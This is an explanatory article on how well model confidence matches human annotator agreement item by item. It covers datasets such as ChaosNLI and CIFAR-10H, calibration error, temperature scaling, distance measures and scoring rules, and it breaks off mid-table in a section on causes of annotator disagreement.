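# Whether a model's confidence follows human agreement, item by item

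## What are model confidence and human agreement?

Model confidence is the probability that a machine-learning model gives to its chosen answer. Human agreement is the extent to which people who label the same item, such as an image, a sentence pair or a comment, choose the same label. Researchers compare the two item by item to see whether a model is less confident on items where people disagree, and how closely its probabilities match the share of people who chose each label. The comparison matters in practice because many systems use confidence to decide which items a person will check.

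### One item and a hundred labels

ChaosNLI is a dataset of English texts with 100 labels for each item. In one item, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise "with a huge parachute attached to them", and the second reads "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Annotators, the people who assign labels, had to decide how the second sentence relates to the first. This task is called natural language inference (NLI), and it has three labels. Entailment means that the second sentence is definitely correct given the first, contradiction means that it is definitely incorrect, and neutral means that it is neither.

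Three of the five original annotators labelled the parachutist pair entailment, and two labelled it neutral. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) collected labels for the same pair from 100 new annotators, of whom 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

An item's label distribution is the share of annotators who chose each label. For the parachutist item, the new vote gave 0.50 for entailment, 0.50 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The most common label is the majority label, and the agreement rate is the share of annotators who chose it, which was 0.60 in the original vote and 0.50 in the new one. Most datasets keep only the majority label, so a model trained on the original record would have seen the item labeled as entailment, with no sign of disagreement. A small number of votes can also hide disagreement.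 When annotators are equally likely to choose either of two labels, five of them can never tie, and about one time in sixteen they will all choose the same one.

Entropy measures how widely the votes spread. Its formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of votes for label i. For the parachutist this gives −(0.5 × log₂ 0.5 + 0.5 × log₂ 0.5) = 1 bit. A unanimous item has an entropy of 0, and an even three-way split reaches the maximum for three labels, about 1.58. *Chaos NLI*, the web page that distributes the data (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020), includes a record with 76 votes for entailment, 20 for neutral and 4 for contradiction, and an entropy of 0.951. The original 3-to-2 vote on the parachutist has a much lower agreement rate but almost the same entropy, 0.971, because entropy also depends on how the minority votes are split.

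### Where a model's confidence comes from

A classifier is a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. Its last layer computes a raw score z for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one: pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). These probabilities form the predicted distribution, and the largest of them is the model's confidence. In the files that Nie and colleagues released, the text classifier BERT-base has scores of −2.01 for entailment, 4.45 for neutral and −2.59 for contradiction on one sentence pair. The softmax converts them into a confidence of 99.8% in neutral. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so on an item with two labels, the larger BERT-Large's scores of 26.05 and 26.23 become 45% and 55%.

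Researchers can compute entropy for a model's predicted distribution as well as for a label distribution, and compare the two. On a sentence pair about paying in duty-free shops, 51 annotators chose entailment, 3 neutral and 46 contradiction, and BERT-Large gave those labels probabilities of 50%, 5% and 45%. On another item, people split 50 to 50, but the same model gave one answer a probability of 99.99%. The dataset's makers picked these items as illustrations, so they don't show how common either outcome is.

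Classifiers of this kind learn to assign labels through fine-tuning, which further trains a model that has already learned general patterns from a large body of data. Fine-tuning uses a smaller set of labelled items and adjusts the model's internal weights until its outputs fit those labels. For the three-label task, Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their models on more than 900,000 sentence pairs, each with one target label.

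A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A base model has been trained only to predict text in this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and several facts about the calendar.

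Developers turn base models into assistants through post-training, which has several stages:

- Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with good responses. According to Lambert, it teaches the model the format of an exchange and lays the basis for following instructions.
- Preference training moves a model towards answers that people prefer. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Large Language Models* (2026) also covers, uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without that second model.
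- Training on checkable answers rewards a model for results that a program can verify, as in mathematics.

None of these stages normally sets an item's label distribution as the target.

Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three main ways, and *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) sorts 27 methods into the same groups. One of the three, token probability, is the closest to a classifier's softmax output. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) give a model a question with four lettered options and read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the point where the answer should begin. They divide each probability by the sum of the four, which gives a full predicted distribution over the options, and take the largest value as the confidence.

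Repeated sampling works without access to those probabilities. Terranova and colleagues ask a model the same question ten times and count the answers. If seven of the ten are B, the model's confidence in B is 0.7. This method takes more computation, and its resolution depends on the number of samples, so ten answers can only measure confidence in steps of 0.1.

Another method is to ask the model to write a number, such as 73%, next to its answer. This works with any model, but the numbers cluster heavily. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, had Qwen3-32B classify all of SST-2, a standard test of positive and negative sentiment. It produced only eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Eight values can capture only coarse differences in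 how a hundred people vote. Still, several commercial services return no token probabilities, so sampling and stated numbers are often the only options.

The three readings differ. Terranova and colleagues tested how well each one matched the share of correct answers on 23 variants of open models. On multiple-choice questions, token probability did best and the stated number did worst. A single method's reading can also change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. Across five models and four sets of questions, the average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Any claim about whether a language model's confidence follows human agreement therefore has to specify the method and the prompt.

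### Datasets with many labels per item

Three datasets supply much of the human side of the comparison.

| Dataset | Items | Possible labels | Number of items | Labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | Sentence pairs and short stories | 3 for pairs, 2 for stories | 4,645 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10H | Small colour photographs | 10 objects and animals | 10,000 | About 51 |
| FER+ | Small grey photographs of faces | 8 emotions | About 35,700 | Up to 10 |

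ChaosNLI adds labels to items from older datasets. The parachutist example comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built SNLI from photo captions and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Online workers saw a caption without its photo and wrote three more: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then each chose a label, so those pairs had five labels including the writer's. Any label with at least three votes became the official answer. About 98% of these pairs had such a label, but only 58% had five identical votes. *Lost in Inference* (2024) explains that MNLI follows a similar procedure with sentences from nine sources of written and spoken American English.

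For the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues took only the development-set items (those set aside for testing during development) on which the official label had exactly three of the five votes. This gave 1,514 items from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, or 15 to 16% of the roughly 10,000 in each set. They chose these items to bring out disagreement, so a model's results on them describe contested items rather than ordinary data. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which the first five annotators had been unanimous. The average entropy was 0.31, compared with 0.80 in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

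The remaining 1,532 items were not selected this way. They are the entire development set of αNLI (abductive natural language inference). Each item gives the beginning and end of a short story, and annotators choose which of two events better explains how one led to the other. In the example they saw, Jenny leaves a window slightly open and comes home to a mess. The better explanation is that a thief broke in, rather than that her husband closed the window.

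Annotation projects often use agreement between annotators to check quality, but here that check would have removed the disagreement being studied. Nie and colleagues instead assembled test items on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had agreed. New annotators had to answer five easy ones correctly, and about 40% of candidates for the SNLI and MNLI parts failed. Those who passed then did ten to twelve training items, with a correction after each error. During the real work, each item had a 10% chance of being a hidden test. The researchers blocked anyone who fell below 75% on these tests or made four errors in a row.

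Average accuracy on the test items levelled off at around 92%, so a few of the hundred votes on any item are probably slips. Slips could explain a 95-to-5 result, but hardly an even split. A separate group of annotators also produced very similar distributions on a random sample of items. However, annotators were instructed to pick the best category even when they felt uncertain, so a 50-to-50 result could come from two confident groups who disagreed or from a hundred people who were all in doubt.

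The additional votes changed the majority label on 24.97% of the SNLI items, 31.77% of the MNLI items and 10.64% of the αNLI items, which originally had one label each. Some reversals were large. One SNLI item pairs a description of a woman on a bench wearing headphones with the statement "A woman is listening to music". The original five annotators favoured entailment by 3 to 2, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral.

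*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, for which people relabeled all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. Each participant sorted 200 images, with an obvious one every 20 trials as an attention check. After removing 14 people who scored below 75% on the checks, the researchers had 511,400 judgments, between 47 and 63 for each image. They chose these images partly because they measure only 32 by 32 pixels. People make so few errors on sharp photographs of clearly distinct objects that a modest number of votes would show almost no variation. Some of the disagreement in CIFAR-10H therefore reflects poor image quality.

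FER+ covers facial expressions, where people may see the face clearly and still disagree about the emotion. Its images come from FER, which two people labeled, according to *A comparative study of emotion recognition methods using facial expressions* (2022). In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to choose one of eight emotions for each face. They first stopped collecting votes for an image once two workers agreed, but the quality was unsatisfactory, so they moved to ten votes per image. On 10,000 of the images, the majority vote of three workers matched that of all ten 46% of the time, compared with about 67% for five workers and over 80% for seven. Unlike CIFAR-10H, FER+ also has multiple votes for its training images, so researchers can use it to train models on label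 distributions as well as to test them.

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found unanimous votes on 35.7% of CIFAR-10H images and 28.0% of FER+ test images. These percentages make the two datasets look more alike than they are, because unanimity is harder to reach among CIFAR-10H's 51 annotators per image than among FER+'s ten. If each annotator picks the wrong label 1% of the time, a clear image will get at least one wrong vote about 40% of the time with 51 annotators and about 10% of the time with ten. Average entropy, which is less sensitive to single votes, was 0.075 for CIFAR-10H and 0.247 for FER+ on a scale from 0 to 1.

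### How systems use confidence

Many systems accept the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and pass the other items to a person. Singh and Pakrashi point to similar rules in clinical decision support and in choosing which new data people should label. All of these rules rely on low confidence to pick out the items that people would find contentious. If a model gives 99.99% confidence to an answer that half of the annotators reject, no practical threshold will send that item to a reviewer.

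The method used to read a model's confidence also affects how many items people must review. In the sentiment test with only eight confidence values, Merdjanovska and colleagues could reach 97.9% accuracy on the accepted items by setting aside 23.6% of all items. To get above 98%, they had to move to the next available threshold, which set aside 39.7%. When they weighted the stated digits by their token probabilities, which gave 630 different values, setting aside 28.1% was enough to pass 98%. An answer counted as correct if it matched the single label on record, so these accuracy figures cannot show whether the items set aside were the ones people disagree on.

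## How is the match measured, and why does ordinary calibration miss it?

The standard test of a model's confidence also depends on a single correct label for each item. A model is perfectly calibrated to correctness if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p match the label on record. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The paper writes the condition as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1, where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y is the label on record and P̂ is the confidence.

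A dataset rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into bins, such as all those between 0.8 and 0.9. In each bin they compare the share of correct answers with the average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, |Bₘ| is the number in bin m, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose one bin has 60 predictions with average confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.90, and another has 40 with average confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.60. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

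Guo and colleagues used ECE to show that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident. Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by one number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident, and a T below 1 makes every prediction more confident. Developers choose T using labelled items held out of training.

Because ECE averages over groups of predictions, it can be low even when confidence carries no information about individual items. A model that is right 74% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.74 has an ECE of 0, but its confidence is the same whether people all agree on an item or split evenly.

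### Why a perfect copy of the votes scores badly

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) use an imaginary classifier, which they call the oracle, to show a deeper problem. The oracle has access to the annotators' votes and outputs each item's label distribution exactly. If 62 of 100 annotators choose entailment, 25 neutral and 13 contradiction, its probabilities are 0.62, 0.25 and 0.13. Any sensible test of whether a model's confidence follows human agreement should give the oracle a perfect score.

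Expected calibration error (ECE) penalizes an oracle whose confidence on each item equals the agreement rate, the share of annotators who chose the majority label, unless annotators are unanimous on every item. The oracle's top label is always the majority label, which the test counts as correct, so its accuracy is 100% in every bin. Its confidence is below 1 whenever anyone dissents. Accuracy therefore exceeds confidence in every bin that contains a contested item, and the ECE equals 1 minus the average agreement rate.

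Better predictions cannot close this gap, because the oracle's probabilities already match the human shares exactly. Its ECE would fall only if those probabilities moved away from the human shares and towards 100%. A classifier that gave every majority label a probability of 100% would have an ECE of 0, although it would treat the 62-25-13 item and a unanimous item identically. Baan and colleagues also tried a version of ECE that checks the probability of every label separately. On that version, the oracle's error was 16%, compared with 10% for a trained classifier.

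Their alternative is calibration to human agreement, which applies to each item on its own. For an item x and every label c, it requires

f_c(x) = P(Y = c | X = x)

where f_c(x) is the model's probability for label c and the right-hand side is the probability that an annotator would choose c. The observed label distribution serves as an estimate of that probability. This treats annotators as independent draws from one population. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that a crowd may contain groups with different views, in which case the combined distribution may describe none of them.

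ECE still has a use, despite the paper's title. On the 62-25-13 item, someone who wants to know whether the model's answer matches the majority label could reasonably want a confidence of 1, while someone who wants to know how people would vote needs 0.62. ECE tests only for the first. Some tasks also have a true answer that does not depend on the votes, as when doctors disagree about a scan. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) reports that recalibrating a model towards annotators' agreement on such tasks can worsen its calibration to the true label.

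### Measures for individual items

Baan and colleagues propose three measures. In the formulas below, f(x) is the predicted distribution and π(x) is the label distribution.

The human entropy calibration error is the difference between the two entropies:

EntCE(x) = H(f(x)) − H(π(x))

A negative value means the model's probabilities are more concentrated than the votes. The measure doesn't depend on which labels the votes went to. If people split 80 to 20 and the model gives the same two labels 20% and 80%, EntCE is 0.

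The human ranking calibration score is the share of items on which the model puts all the labels in the same order as the annotators do:

RankCS = (1/N) Σₙ [order of f(xₙ) = order of π(xₙ)]

The bracket equals 1 when the orders agree and 0 when they differ. RankCS is stricter than accuracy because it also compares the order of the less popular labels, but it ignores how large the probabilities are.

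The human distribution calibration error is half the sum of the absolute differences:

DistCE(x) = ½ Σ_c |f_c(x) − π_c(x)|

Statisticians call this the total variation distance. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the probability that would have to move between labels to turn one distribution into the other. DistCE is 0.02 and EntCE is 0.07 on the sentence pair about duty-free shops, where people split 51-3-46 and BERT-Large's probabilities were 50%, 5% and 45%. DistCE is 0.50 and EntCE is about −1 on the item where people split evenly and the same model gave 99.99% probability to one answer.

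Many papers instead report a divergence from information theory. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL(π ‖ f) = Σ_c π_c log(π_c / f_c)

It becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to a label that even one annotator chose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) avoids this by comparing each distribution with their average, m = ½(π + f):

JSD(π, f) = ½ KL(π ‖ m) + ½ KL(f ‖ m)

With base-2 logarithms, JSD runs from 0 to 1. If people split 50 to 50 between two labels and the model gives one of them 100%, the JSD is 0.31. Some papers take the square root and still call it JSD, which would give 0.56. Using natural logarithms, without the square root, would give 0.22. Readers therefore have to check the definition before comparing figures from two papers.

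### Measures across a whole dataset

A correlation shows whether a model's uncertainty rises and falls with human disagreement. For a yes-or-no question on which a share p of annotators answer yes, the variance of the votes is p(1 − p). It is 0 for a unanimous item and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for an even split. Researchers compute this variance vᵢ from the votes on each item i, compute uᵢ in the same way from the model's probability, and correlate the two:

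r = Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)(uᵢ − ū) / √[Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² × Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)²]

Bars denote averages over all items. Some studies of language models use this variance correlation, and when ratings are on a numerical scale, they can use the variance of those ratings.

When labels have no natural order, the variance can be replaced by 1 − Σ_c π_c², the probability that two randomly chosen annotators give different labels. With two labels, this is twice the variance, so the correlation is the same. Klugmann and Kondermann (2025) base a measure of ambiguity on this probability in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*. Kohli (2026) correlates entropies instead, in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Like EntCE, none of these correlations measures whether the model gives the highest probability to the label that people choose most often.

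Another option is to keep ECE but change what counts as correct. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) draws one annotator's label at random for each item, computes ECE against those labels using 15 bins, and averages the results over 100 repetitions. If the oracle's confidence is 0.62, the drawn label matches its answer about 62% of the time, so its error is close to 0. Chance variation in the draws keeps the error slightly above 0.

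Tao and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how far the two versions of ECE can diverge. One of its three clusters is ambiguous, with 70% of labels going to one class and 30% to another. They trained a small network and then fitted its temperature, using majority labels for both. Fitting the temperature lowered ordinary ECE from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised ECE against a random annotator from 6.26% to 9.64%. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which sharpened predictions that were already too confident for the ambiguous cluster.

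This version of ECE still averages over bins of items. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.75 on two items in the same bin, and all annotators agree with its answer on one but only half agree on the other. Average agreement is 75%, so the two errors cancel. With only two labels, DistCE is 0.25 for each item.

### What the measures show on ChaosNLI

Baan and colleagues tested their argument on RoBERTa, a text classifier closely related to BERT. They fine-tuned it on SNLI three times with different random seeds and evaluated it on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They also evaluated a temperature-scaled version and the oracle.

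| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| RankCS (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Average size of EntCE (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Average DistCE (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The exact copy of the human votes has the worst ECE of the three. Its score of 0.25 implies that the average agreement rate on these items was about 75%.

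Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE by almost four-fifths, but the average distance to the human distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The researchers chose the temperature, 2.0, to minimize ECE on the test items. They describe this as an unrealistic upper bound on what the method can do, so a developer should expect a smaller drop in ECE in practice.

Accuracy and RankCS did not change, because dividing an item's scores by the same positive number leaves the labels in the same order. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores is certain to preserve every predicted label. RoBERTa's top label differed from the majority label on about 26% of items. Temperature scaling could make the model less confident in those answers, but could not change its top label to the majority label.

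Temperature scaling also makes some predictions worse, which the averages can hide. Baan and colleagues plotted DistCE for all items and found fewer very large errors after temperature scaling, but also fewer items with almost no error. Average EntCE went from −0.26 to 0.12, so predictions went from too concentrated to too spread out on average. A single temperature spreads out the predictions on clear items as well as contested ones.

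To get a realistic target for judging whether a DistCE of 0.22 is large, the researchers drew 20 of each item's 100 votes and treated the resulting shares as a classifier's output. They repeated the draw to create a second classifier. When an item's votes split evenly between two labels, the shares in such a sample differ from those in the full vote by about 0.08 on average.

They then compared how DistCE was distributed across items. The KL divergence between the two human samples' error distributions was 0.004. From the first human sample, it was 0.688 to RoBERTa and 0.611 to the temperature-scaled version. These values are more than 150 times as large, but dividing by a number so close to zero can exaggerate a difference. Total variation distance, which is easier to interpret, was 0.022 between the two human samples, 0.500 for RoBERTa and 0.454 after temperature scaling. The 20 votes came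 from the same 100 that served as the reference, which makes the human samples look slightly better than 20 new annotators would, but this advantage is far too small to explain the gap.

The conflict between ECE and human agreement also appears in classifiers without access to the votes on the test items. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, another text classifier, on ChaosNLI items with either majority labels or full label distributions as targets. On held-out items, the version trained on majority labels had better ECE (0.036 vs. 0.098) but worse KL divergence from the human distribution (0.226 vs. 0.136). Selecting by ECE would therefore have favored the model that matched the votes less closely.

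### Order and level

A match in order means the model is less confident on items where people disagree more. A match in level means the probability it gives each label also equals the share of people who chose that label. The invented example below has four items with two labels each, and compares two models that always prefer the majority label.

| Item | Agreement rate | Confidence of model A | Confidence of model B |
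|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Average DistCE | | 0.305 | 0.040 |
| Correlation with agreement rate | | 1 | −1 |

Model A puts the items in the right order, although its confidence is about 30 percentage points too high. Model B's probabilities are close to the human shares, but it is most confident where people agree least. Probabilities that are close to the human shares but not equal to them can still put the items in the wrong order, especially when all the items have similar agreement rates. If agreement in the dataset ranged from even splits to unanimity, a model could not reverse the order and still have an average DistCE of 0.04.

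The kind of match required depends on the use. A team that can review 500 items a week needs only the right order, because it can start with the least confident predictions and stop at 500. A rule such as "review every item on which more than 30% of people would disagree" also requires the right level.

Temperature scaling changes the level, and with two labels it cannot change the order. Let d be the gap between an item's higher and lower raw score. The softmax then gives

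confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / T))

At any positive temperature T, confidence rises with the gap d, so changing T doesn't change how items rank by confidence. For example, gaps of 4 and 1 give confidences of 0.98 and 0.73 when T is 1, and 0.88 and 0.62 when T is 2. With two labels, entropy falls as confidence rises above one half, so changing T doesn't change how items rank by entropy either.

The guarantee does not hold with three labels. Suppose a model gives one item probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and a second item 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01. The first item has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, each new probability is proportional to the square root of the old one. Confidence on the first item falls to 0.46, because both of its other labels gain probability. Confidence on the second falls only to 0.51, so the second item now has the higher confidence.

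In practice such swaps may have little effect. Kohli applied temperature scaling to the classifiers trained on label distributions, and the fitted temperatures were between 1.16 and 1.26. The average KL divergence improved from 0.135 to 0.127, while the correlation between model and human entropy rose only from 0.652 to 0.654. Larger temperatures could reorder more items.

### What happens with few annotators

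All of these measures treat the observed votes as the true label distribution, but a small group of annotators gives only a noisy estimate of it. If five people label an item on which the whole population would split 50 to 50, the chance of a 3-to-2 vote in either direction is 20 in 32, which puts the observed share 0.1 away from the true share. A 4-to-1 vote in either direction has a 10 in 32 chance and an error of 0.3, and a unanimous vote has a 2 in 32 chance and an error of 0.5. The average error is (20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5) / 32 ≈ 0.19.

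A model that correctly gave each label 50% for this item would therefore have an expected DistCE of 0.19. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of votes.

| Votes per item | Average error of the observed share | Average observed agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 10, as in most of FER+ | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 51, as in CIFAR-10H | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| 100, as in ChaosNLI | 0.04 | 0.54 |

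The true agreement rate is 0.50 in every row, so small groups make people look more united than they are. Entropy has the same bias. With five votes, the observed entropy of this item averages 0.83 bits instead of 1 bit, so a perfect model would look underconfident. Only collecting more votes per item reduces the bias; collecting more items does not help, since each new item has the same bias.

Klugmann and Kondermann show how to express the remaining doubt about a single item. They start with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe which sets of shares are plausible, and add the vote counts to its parameters. For the parachutist item from ChaosNLI, if all splits between entailment and neutral are equally plausible at the start, the original 3-to-2 vote leaves a 95% probability that the true share for entailment is between 22% and 88%. The later 50-to-50 vote narrows that range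 to 40–60%.

Having few votes per item also makes the order of items by entropy less reliable. Kohli drew small samples from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item and correlated the entropy of each sample with the entropy of the full vote. The correlation was 0.44 for 3 votes, 0.74 for 10 and 0.85 for 20. Even a model whose entropy matched that of the full vote on every item would achieve a correlation of only 0.44 on a test set with three votes per item. A weak correlation on such a dataset may be due as much to the small number of annotators as to the model.

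### Is DistCE a proper scoring rule?

According to Baan and colleagues, one advantage of DistCE is that it is a proper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain the term in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. Under an improper rule, a model can improve its expected score by moving its probabilities away from the true ones.

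A simple case tests the claim. Suppose 70% of people would choose label A and 30% label B, and the dataset contains one randomly chosen person's vote. If the model's probability for A is q, DistCE is 1 − q when the vote is A and q when it is B. The expected value is

0.7 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q = 0.7 − 0.4q

The expected distance keeps falling as q rises. Predicting the true answer, 0.7, gives an expected distance of 0.42, while predicting 1.0 gives 0.30.

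Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, prove in general that for events with two outcomes, the expected absolute error is lowest when the forecast puts all its probability on the more likely outcome, so absolute error is an improper scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery cite a related result. If a symmetric distance comes from a proper scoring rule, then for two outcomes it must be a linear function of (p − q)². DistCE is |p − q|, so it does not come from a proper scoring rule.

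The claim is therefore wrong in the standard sense of the term. DistCE is still a valid distance, and it is 0 only when the two distributions are equal. The flaw's effect depends on the number of votes. With two labels, the prediction that minimises expected DistCE is the median of the vote shares that the annotators could produce. For a true 70-30 split and five votes, the median is 0.80, which has an expected distance of 0.167, compared with 0.173 for the correct prediction of 0.70. With 10 or 100 votes, the median is 0.70.

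Items with high agreement need more votes. If 90% of people would choose the same label, five annotators will all choose it 59% of the time, so a prediction of 100% has the lowest expected distance from their votes. On a dataset with five votes per item, DistCE can favour an overconfident model over an accurate one. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item, so this problem is too small to affect the conclusions Baan and colleagues draw from it.

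JSD has a milder form of the same flaw. When the true split is 70-30 and an item has only one vote, the prediction with the lowest expected JSD gives the majority answer a probability of about 0.82 instead of 0.70.

Two older rules avoid the problem, and Gneiting and Raftery show that both are strictly proper. The Brier score is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the rest. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen label. Its negative is the log loss, for which lower is better. The table shows the expected results for a single vote on the 70-30 item, with natural logarithms for the log loss.

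| Probability for label A | DistCE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (true share) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | Infinite |

Both rules also work with several votes per item. If s_c is the observed share for label c, π_c is now the true share and n is the number of votes, the expected squared error is

E[Σ_c (f_c − s_c)²] = Σ_c (f_c − π_c)² + Σ_c π_c(1 − π_c) / n

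The last term is the noise from having few annotators. It adds 0.10 for a true 50-50 item with five votes, but it adds the same amount for every model. Few votes therefore raise the Brier score without changing which model has the best expected score. The expected value of the log loss against the observed shares, −Σ_c s_c log f_c, does not depend on the number of votes.

The two rules differ most when a model is nearly certain. An item's Brier score cannot exceed 2, while its log loss has no upper limit. If a model gives a label a probability of one in a million, a single vote for that label out of 100 adds about 0.14 to the item's log loss and almost nothing to its Brier score. Some votes in ChaosNLI are probably mistakes, so a few extreme predictions can dominate the average log loss.

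A Brier score against the label distribution can also help to separate level from order. Kohli groups predictions into bins and splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared gap between the model's average probability and the average human share in each bin, so lower is better. Resolution measures how much the human shares differ from bin to bin. It is high when the model's probabilities separate items on which people vote differently. Uncertainty depends only on the votes.

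Kohli used this split to examine label smoothing, a training method that adds the same small amount of doubt to every majority label. Moderate smoothing improved reliability from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged, at 0.161 compared with 0.160. The correlation between model and human entropy fell slightly, from 0.487 to 0.460. The smoothed model's probabilities were closer to the human shares on average, but the model was no better at identifying the items on which people disagreed.

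## When people split, is the item difficult or ambiguous?

A label distribution records how people voted but not why they disagreed. Suppose 100 annotators answer two questions. One asks whether 17 × 24 is 408 or 398, and 70 people correctly choose 408. The other asks who won in the sentence "Anna told Maria that she had won", and 70 choose Anna. Both items have an agreement rate of 0.70 and an entropy of 0.88 bits, so DistCE, JSD and the Brier score cannot distinguish them.

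A sum that annotators disagree on is difficult, because it has one right answer that some of them miss. If they disagree about who "she" is in a sentence, and more than one answer is reasonable, the item is ambiguous. A system that passes contested items to a person should send the sum to someone with a calculator and the sentence to someone who can ask who "she" is.

Research on language data often blurs the distinction between difficulty and ambiguity. Many studies use annotator disagreement to estimate how hard an item is for a model, according to *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez, 2025). The paper compares human disagreement with several measures of difficulty taken from 29 models, such as how early in training a model settles on the right label. The measures correlated with disagreement, but the relationship was neither linear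 nor monotonic, so more disagreement did not always mean more difficulty.

### Four causes of a split

Carelessness is the simplest cause of disagreement. A tired or distracted annotator clicks the wrong button or misreads the question. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise as a mismatch between the label a person reports and that person's true judgment, which fits these errors.

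With a difficult item, the reported label matches the person's judgment, but the judgment is wrong. Someone who calculates 17 × 24 and forgets to carry a digit believes the answer is 388.

When an item is ambiguous, the item itself causes the split. The sentence about Anna and Maria has two grammatical readings, and nothing in it shows which one the writer meant. Vague instructions have a similar effect, because annotators then answer slightly different questions about the same item.

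Annotators can also hold different beliefs. Two people may understand the remark "You're being ridiculous" the same way and still disagree about whether it is offensive, because they apply different standards. Rewording the remark would not settle their disagreement.

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of how annotators justify the outcomes of legal cases, compares several other ways of dividing the causes. One lists the annotator, the data and the context, which includes changes in a person's state of mind over time. Another adds annotator error and imprecise labelling schemes. The four causes can also combine, because a long and ambiguous text is harder to read and makes slips more likely.

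### What would tell the causes apart

Researchers cannot identify the cause of a split from votes alone, so they need to collect other data. The table shows how each check should affect a 70-30 split that has only one cause.

| Cause | More time or expertise | A clarified question | Asking the same person again | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Split shrinks | Little change | Answer often changes | Reason does not fit the item |
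| Difficulty | Split shrinks towards the right answer | Little change | Person may repeat the error | Reason contains a mistake |
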